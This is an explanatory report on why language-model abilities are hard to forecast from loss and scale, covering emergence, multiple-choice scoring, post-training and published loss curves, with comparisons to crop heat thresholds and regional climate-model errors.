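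These jumps happen during a single training run, whereas Wei and colleagues described jumps between model sizes. An ability can appear suddenly in every successful run while the share of successful runs rises gradually with model size, as in Zhao and colleagues' addition experiments. The evidence also comes from small models, which Baherwani and colleagues tested mainly with single prompts.

A real jump may still be predictable if something inside the model changes beforehand. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports that in 80 runs of small networks, an ability appeared at about 1.19 times the training step at which a known internal precursor appeared. If the precursor appeared at step 10,000, the ability would be expected around step 11,900. Loss curves helped rank the runs but gave no advance warning. The method works only if researchers already know which precursor to look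 for, and it is not yet established for the largest models.

A sudden jump is only one of several ways a score can depart from a smooth trend. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18, or 39%. Scores on the others jumped, got worse with scale, rose and fell, were very noisy or had no trend. Some of these patterns depend on how researchers run the test. For example, scores on the BoolQ benchmark seemed to have no trend in one set of models because the models' losses were too similar, but a trend was visible in another set with a wider range of losses.

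*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, recommends several checks before calling an ability emergent. Researchers should replace exact matching with a continuous score where possible, look at easy and hard questions separately, vary the prompts, and search for gradual changes inside the model. A jump that remains after these checks is more likely to be a change in the model than in its score.

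### Why wrong answers matter

Multiple-choice scores are often hard to predict even when they don't jump. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the step in calculating a score where its relationship with scale breaks down. Across five model families and twelve benchmarks, they measured how the score on each question correlated with training compute within a family. The numbers below come from ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and the other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

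1. The calculation starts with the log-likelihood of the correct option, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to it among all possible continuations. For about 90% of the questions, its correlation with compute was above 0.75.
2. Exponentiating the log-likelihood gives the probability itself. This does not change the order of the models, so correlations based on rank stay the same.
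3. Dividing by the total probability of all the listed options gives the correct option's share. Only 40% of the questions now had a correlation above 0.75.
4. Testers can turn the shares into a Brier score, which made little difference to the correlations, or into accuracy, which lowered them further. Accuracy is 1 if the correct option has the largest share and 0 otherwise.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this order across all combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic. It held in at least 82.4% of cases for Pearson correlation, which measures how close a relationship is to a straight line. For Spearman and Kendall correlation, which compare ranks, it held in at least 85.6% and 90.4% of cases, respectively.

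The big drop occurs when the wrong options enter the calculation. These made-up numbers show how a better model can lose a point:

| | Correct option | Wrong option A | Wrong option B | Wrong option C | Correct option's share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 50% | 1 |
| Larger model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 33% | 0 |

The larger model gives the correct answer five times the probability, and its loss on that answer falls from 3.9 to 2.3. But it now gives option A an even higher probability. The probability of the correct answer is enough to predict the score only when it is above one half.

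In the real models, the probabilities of correct and wrong options tended to rise together as compute increased. But for the same probability of the correct option, that of the wrong ones could differ by several orders of magnitude. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, averaging over many questions does not remove the problem. Accuracy depends on whether one particular wrong option overtakes the correct one, so the fluctuations do not simply cancel.

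Part of the final drop, from shares to accuracy, occurs because accuracy on a single question can only be 0 or 1, which limits its correlation with compute. If only the largest of eight models gets a question right, the rank correlation is just 0.58, even though nothing irregular has happened. The earlier fall from 90% to 40% is better evidence because shares are continuous. It also shows that smooth measures are not always predictable.

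Schaeffer and colleagues suggested forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question, but left open whether this would work. The usual method is to fit a curve that converts loss into a score, which treats the effect of the wrong options as the same for every model with that loss. Hu and colleagues noted that extrapolating task scores remains difficult even with carefully chosen measures.

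### Crops and heat

Heat damage to crops raises many of the same questions as language models do, though crop researchers have not made the comparison. *Nonlinear temperature effects indicate severe damages to U.S. crop yields* (Schlenker and Roberts, 2009) combined harvest records from most US counties for 1950 to 2005 with estimates of how long the crops spent at each temperature. Corn yields rose gently with temperature up to 29°C, then fell much more steeply above it. Soybeans and cotton showed the same pattern, with turning points at 30°C and 32°C. Replacing one full day at 29°C with a full day at 40°C lowered the year's corn yield by about 7%.

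An average temperature can hide this damage. A day with 12 hours at 18°C and 12 hours at 40°C has the same average as a day that stays at 29°C, the best temperature for corn. If half a day at 40°C does half the damage of a full day, as the researchers' method assumes, the hot hours would reduce the year's yield by about 3.5%. A regional average can hide damage in the same way. If half of the region's fields are at 25°C and half at 33°C, the average is again 29°C, but half of the corn is too hot.

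Averaging yields across counties also hides the threshold. As the climate warms, hotter counties pass the threshold earlier and more often than cooler ones, some of which may benefit at first. So the regional average can decline gradually even when each county's yield responds sharply to heat. A researcher with only regional averages might fit a gentle curve and extrapolate it too far.

The two methods give very different forecasts, even with the same climate model. Assuming that crops stay where they grow now, Schlenker and Roberts projected that yields would fall by 30 to 46% by the end of the century under slow warming and by 63 to 82% under rapid warming. A straight-line model based on average growing-season temperature gave changes of −16% to +3% under slow warming and −30% to +6% under rapid warming. The detailed model also predicted yields more accurately than earlier models in years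 not used to fit it.

Later studies support these thresholds. *Consistent negative response of US crops to high temperatures* (2017) found that nine crop models, which simulate how plants grow, reproduced the heat damage seen in unirrigated corn and soybeans. Dhaliwal and Williams (2022), in *Evidence of sweet corn yield losses from rising temperatures*, studied 16,040 fields and found harm above 30°C. During flowering, each degree day above that temperature, equivalent to one day at 31°C, reduced yields by 2% in rain-fed fields but only 0.5% in irrigated ones. The damage therefore depends on more than temperature, and farmers with enough water can reduce it.

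It is less clear how far farmers will adapt. Schlenker and Roberts found little sign of past adaptation to heat. The relationship between heat and yields was similar in northern and southern states and the same before and after 1978, although average yields had roughly doubled. *Maladaptation of U.S. corn and soybeans to a changing climate* (2021) found that both crops did become more tolerant of heat and drought over about six decades, but that this made yields in normal weather lower than they would otherwise have been.

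The most comprehensive estimate comes from *Impacts of climate change on global agriculture accounting for adaptation* (Hultgren, Carleton and colleagues, 2025), which used data on six staple crops in 12,658 regions. Hultgren and colleagues estimated that, even after adaptation, each degree of global warming would reduce food production by 120 kilocalories per person per day, or 4.4% of recommended consumption. Today's most productive farming regions accounted for most of the losses, which the researchers attributed to those regions' favourable climates and limited adaptation so far. The global rate is useful for estimating total food supply, but it doesn't show when a particular county will have too many hot days.

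These projections also depend on the effect of carbon dioxide, which can help plants grow. Schlenker and Roberts could not separate this effect from improvements in farming. The crop models in the 2017 study included the carbon dioxide effect and still projected harm from high temperatures.

### When the threshold is what matters

Researchers can test whether a scoring rule created a jump by scoring the same model outputs with a different rule. The jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic disappeared under this test. The threshold for corn comes from the plants' response to heat. Farmers measure yield in bushels per acre, which can change by any amount, so the measurement does not create the threshold. But if a government counted only failed harvests, defined as those below half the normal yield, that definition would add a second threshold to its statistics.

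Most research on climate and crops deals with expected yields, according to *Using insurance data to quantify the multidimensional impacts of warming temperatures* (2020), but unexpected shortfalls often come with large price spikes and social unrest. Expected yields alone can't forecast these shortfalls. *Interactions Between Climate Mean and Variability Drive Future Agroecosystem Vulnerability* (2025) found that changes in average conditions and in their variability interact, probably because plant growth falls sharply above a certain temperature. The same increase in variability does more harm where the average is already close to that temperature.

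The right measure for a language model depends on the consequences of an error. If someone checks each answer and can easily fix a wrong token, the average number of errors is a good guide to the model's usefulness. But a program with one wrong token may not run at all, and an unattended agent may have no one to correct it. At an accuracy of 0.95 per token, nearly two in three 20-token answers contain an error, so exact matching is the more relevant measure for these uses, even though it makes progress look sudden.

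A developer who needs the exact-match score can still forecast the smoother quantity first and calculate the score from it. This works for the 20-token answer because the formula is known, at least when errors are independent. Forecasting multiple-choice accuracy also requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options. For an ability like those in the Pythia reruns, even the probability of the correct token may not help much to predict when the ability will appear, since it stays near zero until the model has learned which part of the input to use.

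## How well regional climate change has been projected

In *Predicting climate change*, Shaw lists the faster warming of land than ocean and the strong warming of the Arctic among the changes that scientists predicted decades before observing them. Both have fairly simple causes. Land loses less heat through evaporation than the ocean does, and when Arctic ice and snow melt, the darker surface underneath absorbs more sunlight.

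Shaw's list also includes cooling of the Southern Ocean, the sea around Antarctica. The newer models do worse here. *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations* (Simpson, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) reports that their runs rarely reproduce the slight cooling since 1979 and instead indicate that this ocean should have warmed.

Simpson and colleagues reviewed how well models reproduce 27 observed trends and sorted them into four groups.

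| Verdict | Trends | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Success: right direction and size | 10 | Global mean temperature, Arctic warming, marine heatwaves, heavier downpours worldwide |
| Partial success: right direction, wrong size | 7 | Contrast between wet and dry parts of the tropics, Arctic sea ice |
| Discrepancy | 6 | Tropical Pacific temperatures, summer heat in western and central Europe, humidity in dry regions |
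| Uncertain | 4 | Winter temperatures in central Eurasia, Southern Hemisphere storms |

The list contains only trends that researchers chose to study, so ten out of 27 is not a success rate. Many of the successes are totals or averages over the globe or a hemisphere, while all six discrepancies concern particular regions or types of region. For heavy rain, models and observations broadly agree on the worldwide increase, but the regional pattern is much less certain.

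### Why rainfall is harder than temperature

Warmer air can hold more water vapour. For each degree of warming, the maximum amount grows by a fraction of about L/(R × T²):

- L is the heat needed to evaporate a kilogram of water, about 2.5 million joules.
- R is the gas constant for water vapour, 461 joules per kilogram per kelvin.
- T is the temperature in kelvin.

At 15°C, or 288 K, this gives 6.5% per degree. The figure is slightly higher in colder air, and climate scientists usually round it to 7%.

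Global mean rainfall rises by only about 1 to 3% per degree of warming, because the atmosphere's energy budget limits it. Water vapour releases heat when it condenses into rain, and the atmosphere has to lose that heat, mostly by radiating it away. The world's average rainfall of about a metre a year releases about 80 watts per square metre. If rainfall rose by 7% per degree, each degree would add more than 5 watts per square metre, more than the atmosphere can radiate away.

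This limit also affects the winds. Rainfall is roughly the amount of moisture in the air multiplied by the rate at which air rises. If moisture increases by 7% and rainfall by only 2%, the rising motion has to weaken by about 5%. Simpson and colleagues report that both models and observations show such a weakening, although the models exaggerate it in the tropics.

The energy limit applies to the planet as a whole, so a single region's rainfall can change far more. With 7% more moisture, a region where the rising motion weakens by 15% gets 9% less rain, and one where it strengthens by 15% gets 23% more. A forecaster who knows the moisture change exactly but not the wind change can't tell whether the region will get wetter or drier.

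Climate scientists distinguish thermodynamic change, the direct effects of heat and moisture, from circulation change, the effects of shifting winds and currents. In a 2014 paper, Theodore Shepherd argued that thermodynamic change is well understood, but that models often give different results for circulation. *Global emergence of regional heatwave hotspots outpaces climate model simulations* (Kornhuber, Bartusek and colleagues, 2024) cites Shepherd's paper when describing circulation as a major source of uncertainty that also affects rainfall.

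The division is useful, but thermodynamic projections can fail too. According to models, the air near the ground in dry regions should have gained moisture at close to 7% per degree of warming. Simpson and colleagues report that observations show no gain on average.

### Where models and observations disagree

The most prominent mismatch is in the tropical Pacific, where the western side has warmed more than the eastern side over recent decades. Most models suggest that greenhouse gases should have warmed the eastern side more. Simpson and colleagues compared the observed trend in the temperature difference between the two sides from 1979 to 2023 with the trends in 495 model runs. Only one run had a trend as large as the average of 200 observational estimates, and only 20 had one as large as the lowest estimate.

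East Africa's "long rains" of March to May declined in the late twentieth century, although most models simulated an increase. The rains have since partly recovered, and over the past four decades some data sets show a slight increase and others little change. Slow swings in the temperature of the Indian and Pacific Oceans probably caused much of the decline. Models that use observed ocean temperatures reproduce it better than models that calculate their own, so the error may come from the simulated ocean temperatures rather than from how the models simulate rain over Africa.

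Climate models have mostly underestimated the increase in extreme heat in western Europe. In *Heat extremes in Western Europe increasing faster than simulated*, Vautard, Cattiaux and colleagues (2023) studied the hottest day of each summer from 1950 to 2022. That day's temperature rose by 3.4°C for each degree of global warming, and only 4 of 273 model runs showed a larger rise.

Vautard and colleagues then estimated how much of the rise came from changes in the winds. For each summer day, they found other summer days with similar air flow over Europe and the North Atlantic. They adjusted the temperatures of those days to the global warming level of 2022 and substituted them for the original day's temperature. The adjustment removes the direct effect of global warming, so any remaining trend should come from changes in how often each kind of flow occurs.

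The remaining trend was 0.8°C per degree of global warming, with an uncertainty range of 0.2 to 1.4°C. A different statistical method gave 0.56°C. Most of the effect came from days with southerly flow, which brings hot air to western Europe. These days became 43% more frequent per degree of global warming, with an uncertainty range of 10 to 76%.

All 170 runs that the researchers could analyse in this way had a realistic average frequency of southerly flow, but none had a circulation trend as large as the observed one. Reproducing the present climate is therefore weak evidence that a model will get the changes right. Falasca (2026) makes a similar point in *Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators*. Neural networks trained to imitate the climate can reproduce its usual statistics and still respond wrongly to external forcing.

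Some regions have warmed less than models suggest. *Externally forced circulation changes amplify Northern mid-latitude regional heat extremes* (Singh, Sippel and colleagues, 2025) compared the hottest five-day period of each year in western Europe and the Midwestern United States from 1979 to 2021. These periods warmed by more than 3°C per degree of global warming in Europe but cooled slightly in the Midwest. Circulation changes added about 1°C in Europe and subtracted about 1°C in the Midwest. An average over both regions would hide much of this difference.

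Kornhuber and colleagues looked for similar problems over all land. For each place and year from 1958 to 2022, they subtracted the 87.5th percentile of daily maximum temperatures, which represents a typical summer day, from the 99th percentile, which represents the hottest days. The difference grew in northwestern Europe, central China, Japan and Korea, eastern Australia, the Arabian Peninsula and several other regions, which means that extreme heat increased faster there than ordinary summer heat.

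The 49 model runs reproduced moderate trends well but not the strongest ones. The land area where the difference grew by more than 0.5°C per decade was about four times as large in the observation-based data as in the models. Models also underestimated how much the difference narrowed in some places, such as Siberia. The models' trends therefore vary too little from place to place, and models can match the typical region well but still make large errors in the regions with the most dangerous heat. The observed trends are also uncertain, because a second data set showed weaker trends in many of these regions.

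### What could explain a mismatch

A mismatch does not prove that a model responds wrongly to greenhouse gases. The table lists the main possible causes, with tests and examples taken largely from Simpson and colleagues.

| Possible cause | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The real climate took an unusual course by chance | Compare observations with many individual runs instead of their mean | Weak winter warming in central Eurasia, at the edge of the models' range |
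| Internal variability in the models is too small | Compare it with long records and reconstructions of past climates | Possibly western European heat |
| Modellers used the wrong forcing | Rerun the same model with revised forcing | Summer storms in the Northern Hemisphere, where new aerosol data seem to have helped |
| Measurements are wrong, short or incomplete | Use several data sets, and sample the model only where measurements exist | Cold extremes in the Northern Hemisphere |
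| The model responds wrongly to forcing | Prescribe one part, such as observed ocean temperatures, and see whether the mismatch disappears | Possibly the tropical Pacific |

After correcting for changes in weather station coverage, researchers found that the coldest night of the year had warmed slightly across the northern middle latitudes, well within the range of model projections. An earlier study had found that it was getting colder, contrary to the models, but the number of stations in the warmer, southern part of this zone had fallen over time, which made the average look colder.

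Agreement with observations can be misleading too. In an older generation of models, only the runs with too much global warming lost as much Arctic sea ice as the real Arctic did. These runs got the ice loss right because one error offset another.

If greenhouse gases are changing the winds over western Europe and models underestimate this effect, Vautard and colleagues expect the gap between models and observations to persist and even grow. If the models instead have too little internal variability, the gap should eventually shrink, but nobody knows whether that will take years or decades. Singh and colleagues used model experiments with prescribed winds and found that external forcing contributed to the circulation changes that amplified regional heat. This at least partly supports the first, more worrying explanation, but those experiments also depend on a climate model.

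Longer records will help, because a forced trend should continue while a chance fluctuation should fade. Planners often can't wait that long, but they can use large ensembles of simulations to estimate how often chance alone would produce the observed trend, provided the model's variability is realistic.

### Whether the standard approach is at fault

Shaw and Stevens (2025) argue in *The other climate crisis* that the regional mismatches may have a deeper cause. What they call climate science's "standard approach" applies physical laws on the assumption that large and small scales are well separated. Engineers make a similar assumption when they calculate the pressure in a tyre without tracking each molecule, because molecules are so much smaller than the tyre that only their average behaviour matters.

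The atmosphere has no such clear gap, because its motions come in every size from small gusts to storms that cover much of a continent. According to the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's account of the paper, changes in the large-scale circulation in the tropics grow out of instabilities at small and intermediate scales, a process missing from current climate models. If a cluster of thunderstorms can shift the winds over an ocean basin, a formula that calculates the storms from the average state of each grid cell may miss the shift.

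The approach worked well for global warming and for the vertical structure of the atmosphere. According to Shaw's slides, this success gave scientists confidence that higher resolution and more computing power would produce finer predictions. They estimated the uncertainty of regional predictions, but these estimates were "never calibrated with observations".

Shaw and Stevens borrow the word "crisis" from philosophers of science, who use it for a period when anomalies and disruptive new methods make researchers lose confidence in their field's dominant approach. Physics went through one before quantum theory. Shaw and Stevens leave open whether climate science is in a crisis, and they accept that the standard approach may yet explain many of the surprises.

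This caution is justified because researchers can probably publish a discrepancy more easily than a success, as Simpson and colleagues point out, and because they will find more mismatches by chance as they test more regions and periods. Even if the models were perfect, about five of 100 unrelated trends would fall outside a range that should contain 95% of outcomes. The mismatch in western Europe's hottest days remained statistically significant after Vautard and colleagues corrected for this problem. The mismatch in the tropical Pacific is also hard to dismiss as chance, because it persists when researchers change the start and end dates.

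Evidence that finer model grids help is mixed. In one model, a finer grid for the atmosphere and ocean reduced the mismatch in ocean temperature trends, although nobody has fully explained why. Kornhuber and colleagues found that grid spacings of 25 to 50 kilometres did not substantially improve how models simulate extreme heat. But such grids are too coarse to simulate individual thunderstorms, so their result is not a fair test of Shaw and Stevens's argument.

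Shaw presents a comparison in which a neural network trained on weather data matched the drying of the southwestern United States better than physics-based models did. Researchers are still testing whether it did so for the right reasons.

The mismatches show that models are missing something in several regions. It is not yet clear whether poor separation of scales is the main cause, because wrong aerosol data or an error in the modeled ocean could produce similar results. The mismatches do not weaken the case for cutting emissions, which rests on global warming and the well-understood physics behind it.

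### How the pattern of warming affects the global mean

So far, regional errors have looked like a problem only for the people who live in those regions. But the pattern of warming also influences how fast the whole planet warms. Climate scientists call this the pattern effect. Van Loon, Rugenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Weakening of the Global Radiative Feedback*, describe the planet's energy balance with this equation:

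N = F + λ·ΔT + ε

- N is the energy imbalance, the rate at which the planet gains heat.
- F is the forcing.
- ΔT is the change in global mean temperature.
- λ is the feedback parameter. It is negative because a warmer planet sends more energy back to space.
- ε is internal variability.

Suppose the forcing is 3 watts per square metre, the planet has warmed by 1°C and ε is zero. If λ is −3, the extra energy lost to space balances the forcing and warming stops. If λ is −2, the planet is still gaining 1 watt per square metre and will keep warming until the total reaches 1.5°C. So two planets with the same forcing and global mean temperature can differ in how much more they will warm.

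The value of λ depends on where the warming occurs. Air rises over the warm western tropical Pacific and carries heat to high altitudes. *Energy budget diagnosis of changing climate feedback* (2023) explains that extra warming there makes the lower atmosphere more stable in distant regions where air sinks. Low clouds then become more common in those regions and reflect more sunlight to space. The same amount of warming elsewhere has a much weaker cooling effect.

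Van Loon and colleagues trained a neural network on climate model runs to calculate the planet's energy response from a map of surface temperatures. They applied it to seven reconstructions of past temperatures up to 2025 to estimate how λ has changed. λ was about −1 in the early to middle twentieth century, reached about −3 in the 30-year periods centred on the mid-1990s, and has since weakened to about −2. Warming in the subtropical northeastern Pacific was an important cause of the recent change.

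A separate climate model, run with observed ocean temperatures up to 2022, confirmed the weakening. So did an estimate based on satellite data, although it put the latest value at −1 or weaker. Van Loon and colleagues suspect that the forcing data behind the satellite estimate are wrong. It is also unclear how much of the change in λ is forced and how much is internal variability.

The pattern effect can mislead people who use past warming to predict future warming. In *Sea-surface temperature pattern effects have slowed global warming*, Armour, Proistosescu and colleagues found that the unusual pattern of sea-surface temperatures in recent decades slowed global warming, so estimates of climate sensitivity that rely on this period are too low. *Greater committed warming after accounting for the pattern effect* estimates how much the planet would eventually warm if forcing stayed at its present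 level. Its best estimate is 1.31°C when the pattern effect is ignored and more than 2°C when it is included.

An earlier sign of this link appeared between 1998 and 2012, when global warming seemed to pause while most model runs showed continued warming. Better temperature data removed part of the gap between the runs and observations. When researchers forced a model's tropical Pacific to follow the observed temperatures, the model reproduced the slowdown.

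The future pattern of Pacific warming is still in dispute. In most models, the winds that blow west across the Pacific weaken, less cold water rises in the east, and the east warms faster. *The Antarctic ozone hole and the pattern effect on climate sensitivity* (2022) also describes the opposite possibility, in which rising cold water keeps the east cool as the rest of the ocean warms, and the larger temperature difference strengthens the winds. If the east eventually catches up, global warming could speed up even if emissions don't change.

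### Whether abilities could affect the loss

If language models had a pattern effect, two models with the same loss but different abilities would improve at different rates with further training. This comparison is the report's own.

The current loss alone is not enough to predict the future loss. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the predicted loss is 2.17 both for a model with 7 billion parameters and 140 billion training tokens and for one with 70 billion parameters and about 41 billion tokens. If developers trained both on 1.4 trillion tokens, the predicted loss would be 2.07 for the smaller model and 1.97 for the larger one. But this difference comes from model size, which the scaling law already includes. In a true pattern effect, abilities would matter for the future loss even among models of the same size with the same training data.

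That could happen if some skills make others easier to learn, as in the domino theory of *Physics of Skill Learning*. A model that happened to learn such a skill early would then have an advantage later over a model that had the same loss at that point because it had learned something else.

The evidence suggests that any such effect is small in ordinary pretraining. Runs that differ only in their random seed can learn different things but still reach nearly the same final loss. If early differences in skill strongly affected later progress, the final losses should differ more. Marin's loss forecast was also accurate without using any information about abilities, but this is weaker evidence. Skills may affect the loss in much the same way in small and large runs, and the fitted constants would then already include the effect.

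Researchers could test this more directly by taking training runs with the same model size, data and loss but different skills, continuing them on identical text, and seeing whether the losses diverge. They could also repeat the test with a different mix of text, since a model that already has the skills needed for the new mix might improve faster. A scaling law fitted to the old mix could then fail for much the same reason as a warming estimate based on an unusual period in the Pacific.

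## AI models with the same loss and different abilities

Two language models with the same loss usually have similar abilities if they were pretrained on the same data and had no further training. But the models that people use have also gone through post-training, and some of them differ widely in ability although their losses are almost identical.

### When the training data are the same

Loss is an average over text, so two models can have the same loss but differ in how well they predict each kind of text. Suppose half of the test text is code and half is prose. A model with a loss of 1.0 on code and 2.0 on prose averages 1.5, and so does a model with 1.4 on code and 1.6 on prose. The first is probably better at programming. Differences like this are likely when developers train models on different mixtures of text.

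Differences in ability between models with the same loss mostly disappear when the models are trained on the same data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues showed in 2025 that such models have equal capabilities even if they differ in size, training settings, architecture or tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens). Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call this the perplexity-capability correspondence. For each task, a single curve relates loss to ability, and every model trained on that data lies close to it. Du and colleagues had seen the same pattern in their models.

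The quantization model suggests a reason, although it is only a theory. If models learn the most useful skills first, two models trained on the same data to the same loss should have learned the same skills. Different data would change the order in which models learn them.

Lourie and colleagues use the correspondence between loss and abilities to learn more from experiments that need little compute. They compared two network designs in small models by loss alone and concluded that one works better as models grow. That conclusion matters to users only if a lower loss also means better abilities, which the correspondence implies as long as the data don't change. Lourie and colleagues expect researchers to need other techniques for experiments that change the data.

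Even with fixed training data, we can't use the correspondence between loss and abilities to predict which abilities a model will have at a loss that no model has reached yet. The correspondence is also only approximate. When Zhao and colleagues retrained models, the exam scores formed two clusters, but the models' training losses did not.

Loss also stops being informative once it can't fall any further. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2023), Liu and colleagues studied simplified data sets on which models could reach the lowest possible loss. They found that models with this same loss could perform differently on later tasks if they were trained for longer after the loss had stopped falling, differed in size, or were trained with different algorithms.

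The models that did better on later tasks tended to be in flatter regions, where small changes to the parameters raise the loss less. If someone adds small random changes with variance v to every parameter of a model at its minimum loss, the loss rises on average by about:

increase in loss = ½ × v × Tr(H)

Tr(H), the trace of the Hessian matrix, is the sum of the loss's curvatures along each parameter. Two models can have the same loss and very different values of Tr(H). Liu and colleagues' result does not contradict the correspondence, because large language models trained on real text have usually not reached the lowest possible loss.

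### A counterexample from chemistry

Some models trained on the same data get worse at useful tasks as their loss falls. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) trained models to fill in hidden symbols in molecules written as strings of symbols. They then tested the models on 36 tasks that involve predicting a molecule's properties.

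They tested the models with fine-tuning and with a linear probe. Fine-tuning trains the whole model further on the new task. A linear probe leaves the model unchanged and trains only a simple formula that computes the answer from the model's internal numbers. They varied one training resource at a time.

| What increased | Pretraining loss | Performance on property tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Model size, from 0.06 to 204 million parameters | Fell | Mostly improved |
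| Training data, from 0.7 to 42.4 billion tokens | Fell | Usually improved up to 2.7 billion tokens, then levelled off or got worse |
| Training time, for one model with 4.9 million parameters | Fell | Levelled off early with fine-tuning and tended to get worse with the linear probe |

In the third experiment, lower loss went with worse linear-probe results on 26 of the 36 tasks. Performance peaked before the model finished its first pass through the data, so repeated data can't explain why performance stopped improving. Unfamiliar molecules don't seem to explain it either, because the model kept getting better at filling in hidden symbols in the molecules used for the property tests, even as their properties became harder to read from its internal representations.

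Sagawa and Kojima also tried the curvature measure that Liu and colleagues had found useful for language, and a measure based on how similarly the two kinds of training would change the model. Neither predicted performance reliably.

These results show that ability does not always follow loss, even when the training data are fixed. The task also has to depend on what the model learns from predicting its training data. An exam question in English looks much like the text that language models train on, whereas a molecule's toxicity does not appear anywhere in its string of symbols. The chemistry models were also tiny by current standards, so the study provides little evidence about how often large language models have this problem.

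### The loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic

Until late 2026, outsiders could hardly study the question in the most capable models, because developers kept the models' losses secret. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He wrote that the need for shared safety measures outweighed the disadvantage of showing competitors where OpenAI stood.

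Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the leader of the 2020 study of scaling laws, replied on 4 December with his company's curve. His article, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), also compared the losses with a capability index, which combines a model's benchmark scores. The index is Anthropic's internal version of one created by the research organisation Epoch AI. The table gives some of the figures, which come from a Chinese report on the article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

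| Model | Loss, as its developer measures it | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| **Anthropic** | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
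| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss fell by 0.002. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the index rose by another 27 points while the loss fell by 0.141, so no fixed conversion from loss to ability could fit both steps.

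Ranking models by loss can also put them in the wrong order of ability. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the index. Anthropic's unreleased model from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 and scored 1.6 points lower, but a gap that small may be noise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses the original index, gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro an uncertainty range almost seven points wide.

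Over longer periods, the two measures move together. Every 2026 Claude model in the table has a lower loss and a much higher index than the three Sonnet models. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) found it fascinating how well loss still tracks the performance people notice in practice. The table supports this for big improvements but not for models with similar losses.

### How post-training changes ability

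The mismatch exists mainly because the published losses were measured before post-training. Later reinforcement learning on science problems or coding can raise a model's score a great deal, but the loss in the table stays the same because nobody measures it again.

Pretraining loss is a poor measure of the gains from reinforcement learning. A pretrained model might be able to solve a certain kind of problem but take the right approach in only 5% of attempts. Reinforcement learning rewards the successful attempts, which makes that approach more likely. The model's score could rise from 5% to 90% with little change in its ability to predict the next token of an ordinary document.

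According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the surrounding software, such as tools for running code, lets it apply the knowledge. Pretraining still limits what the later stages can build on. This fits Kaplan's remark, which Faisal (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

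OpenAI's o1 and o3 are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Their losses are so close to GPT-4o's that all three may have started from the same pretrained model or very similar ones. The same is true of the three Sonnet models. If so, the models in each group differ almost only in their post-training, and comparing them is close to a controlled experiment on its effects.

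In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the whole OpenAI curve. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that period therefore came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception.

This is consistent with the perplexity-capability correspondence, which applies to pretrained models with the same training data. But companies change their data between generations and put very different amounts of effort into post-training, so a forecaster with an excellent curve from loss to ability for one set of pretrained models may still badly mispredict the abilities of the next product.

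### Why the two companies' losses cannot be compared

Each company uses its own test data and units, so the losses in the table can't be compared directly between companies. Anthropic's losses are less than a third of OpenAI's, but this does not mean that its models predict text three times as well. OpenAI's test data come from its internal code, which outsiders can't use to test other models.

Loss per token also depends on the tokenizer. Suppose two models' errors on a passage each add up to 90. If one model's tokenizer divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other's into 150, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.60, even though both predicted the passage equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this problem. If the passage has 450 characters, both models would have a loss of 0.20 per character.

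Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warned on the day OpenAI published its curve that differences between tokenizers would distort any shared limit. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, so its loss per token would look lower than that of an equally good OpenAI model. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this would not be hard. They are probably right about tokenizers, but a fair comparison would also need shared test text that neither company had used in training.

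According to Kaplan, outsiders can compare only the shapes of the two curves. Even this requires care. Partly random text has a higher minimum loss than repetitive text, so the same improvement in a model can look steep on one test set and shallow on another.

Comparisons within one company can go wrong too. thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer uses fewer tokens for the same text, the loss per token goes up, which could hide some progress. The change would not affect comparisons among GPT-4o, o1 and o3 if they all use the new tokenizer.

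### Two accelerations at different times

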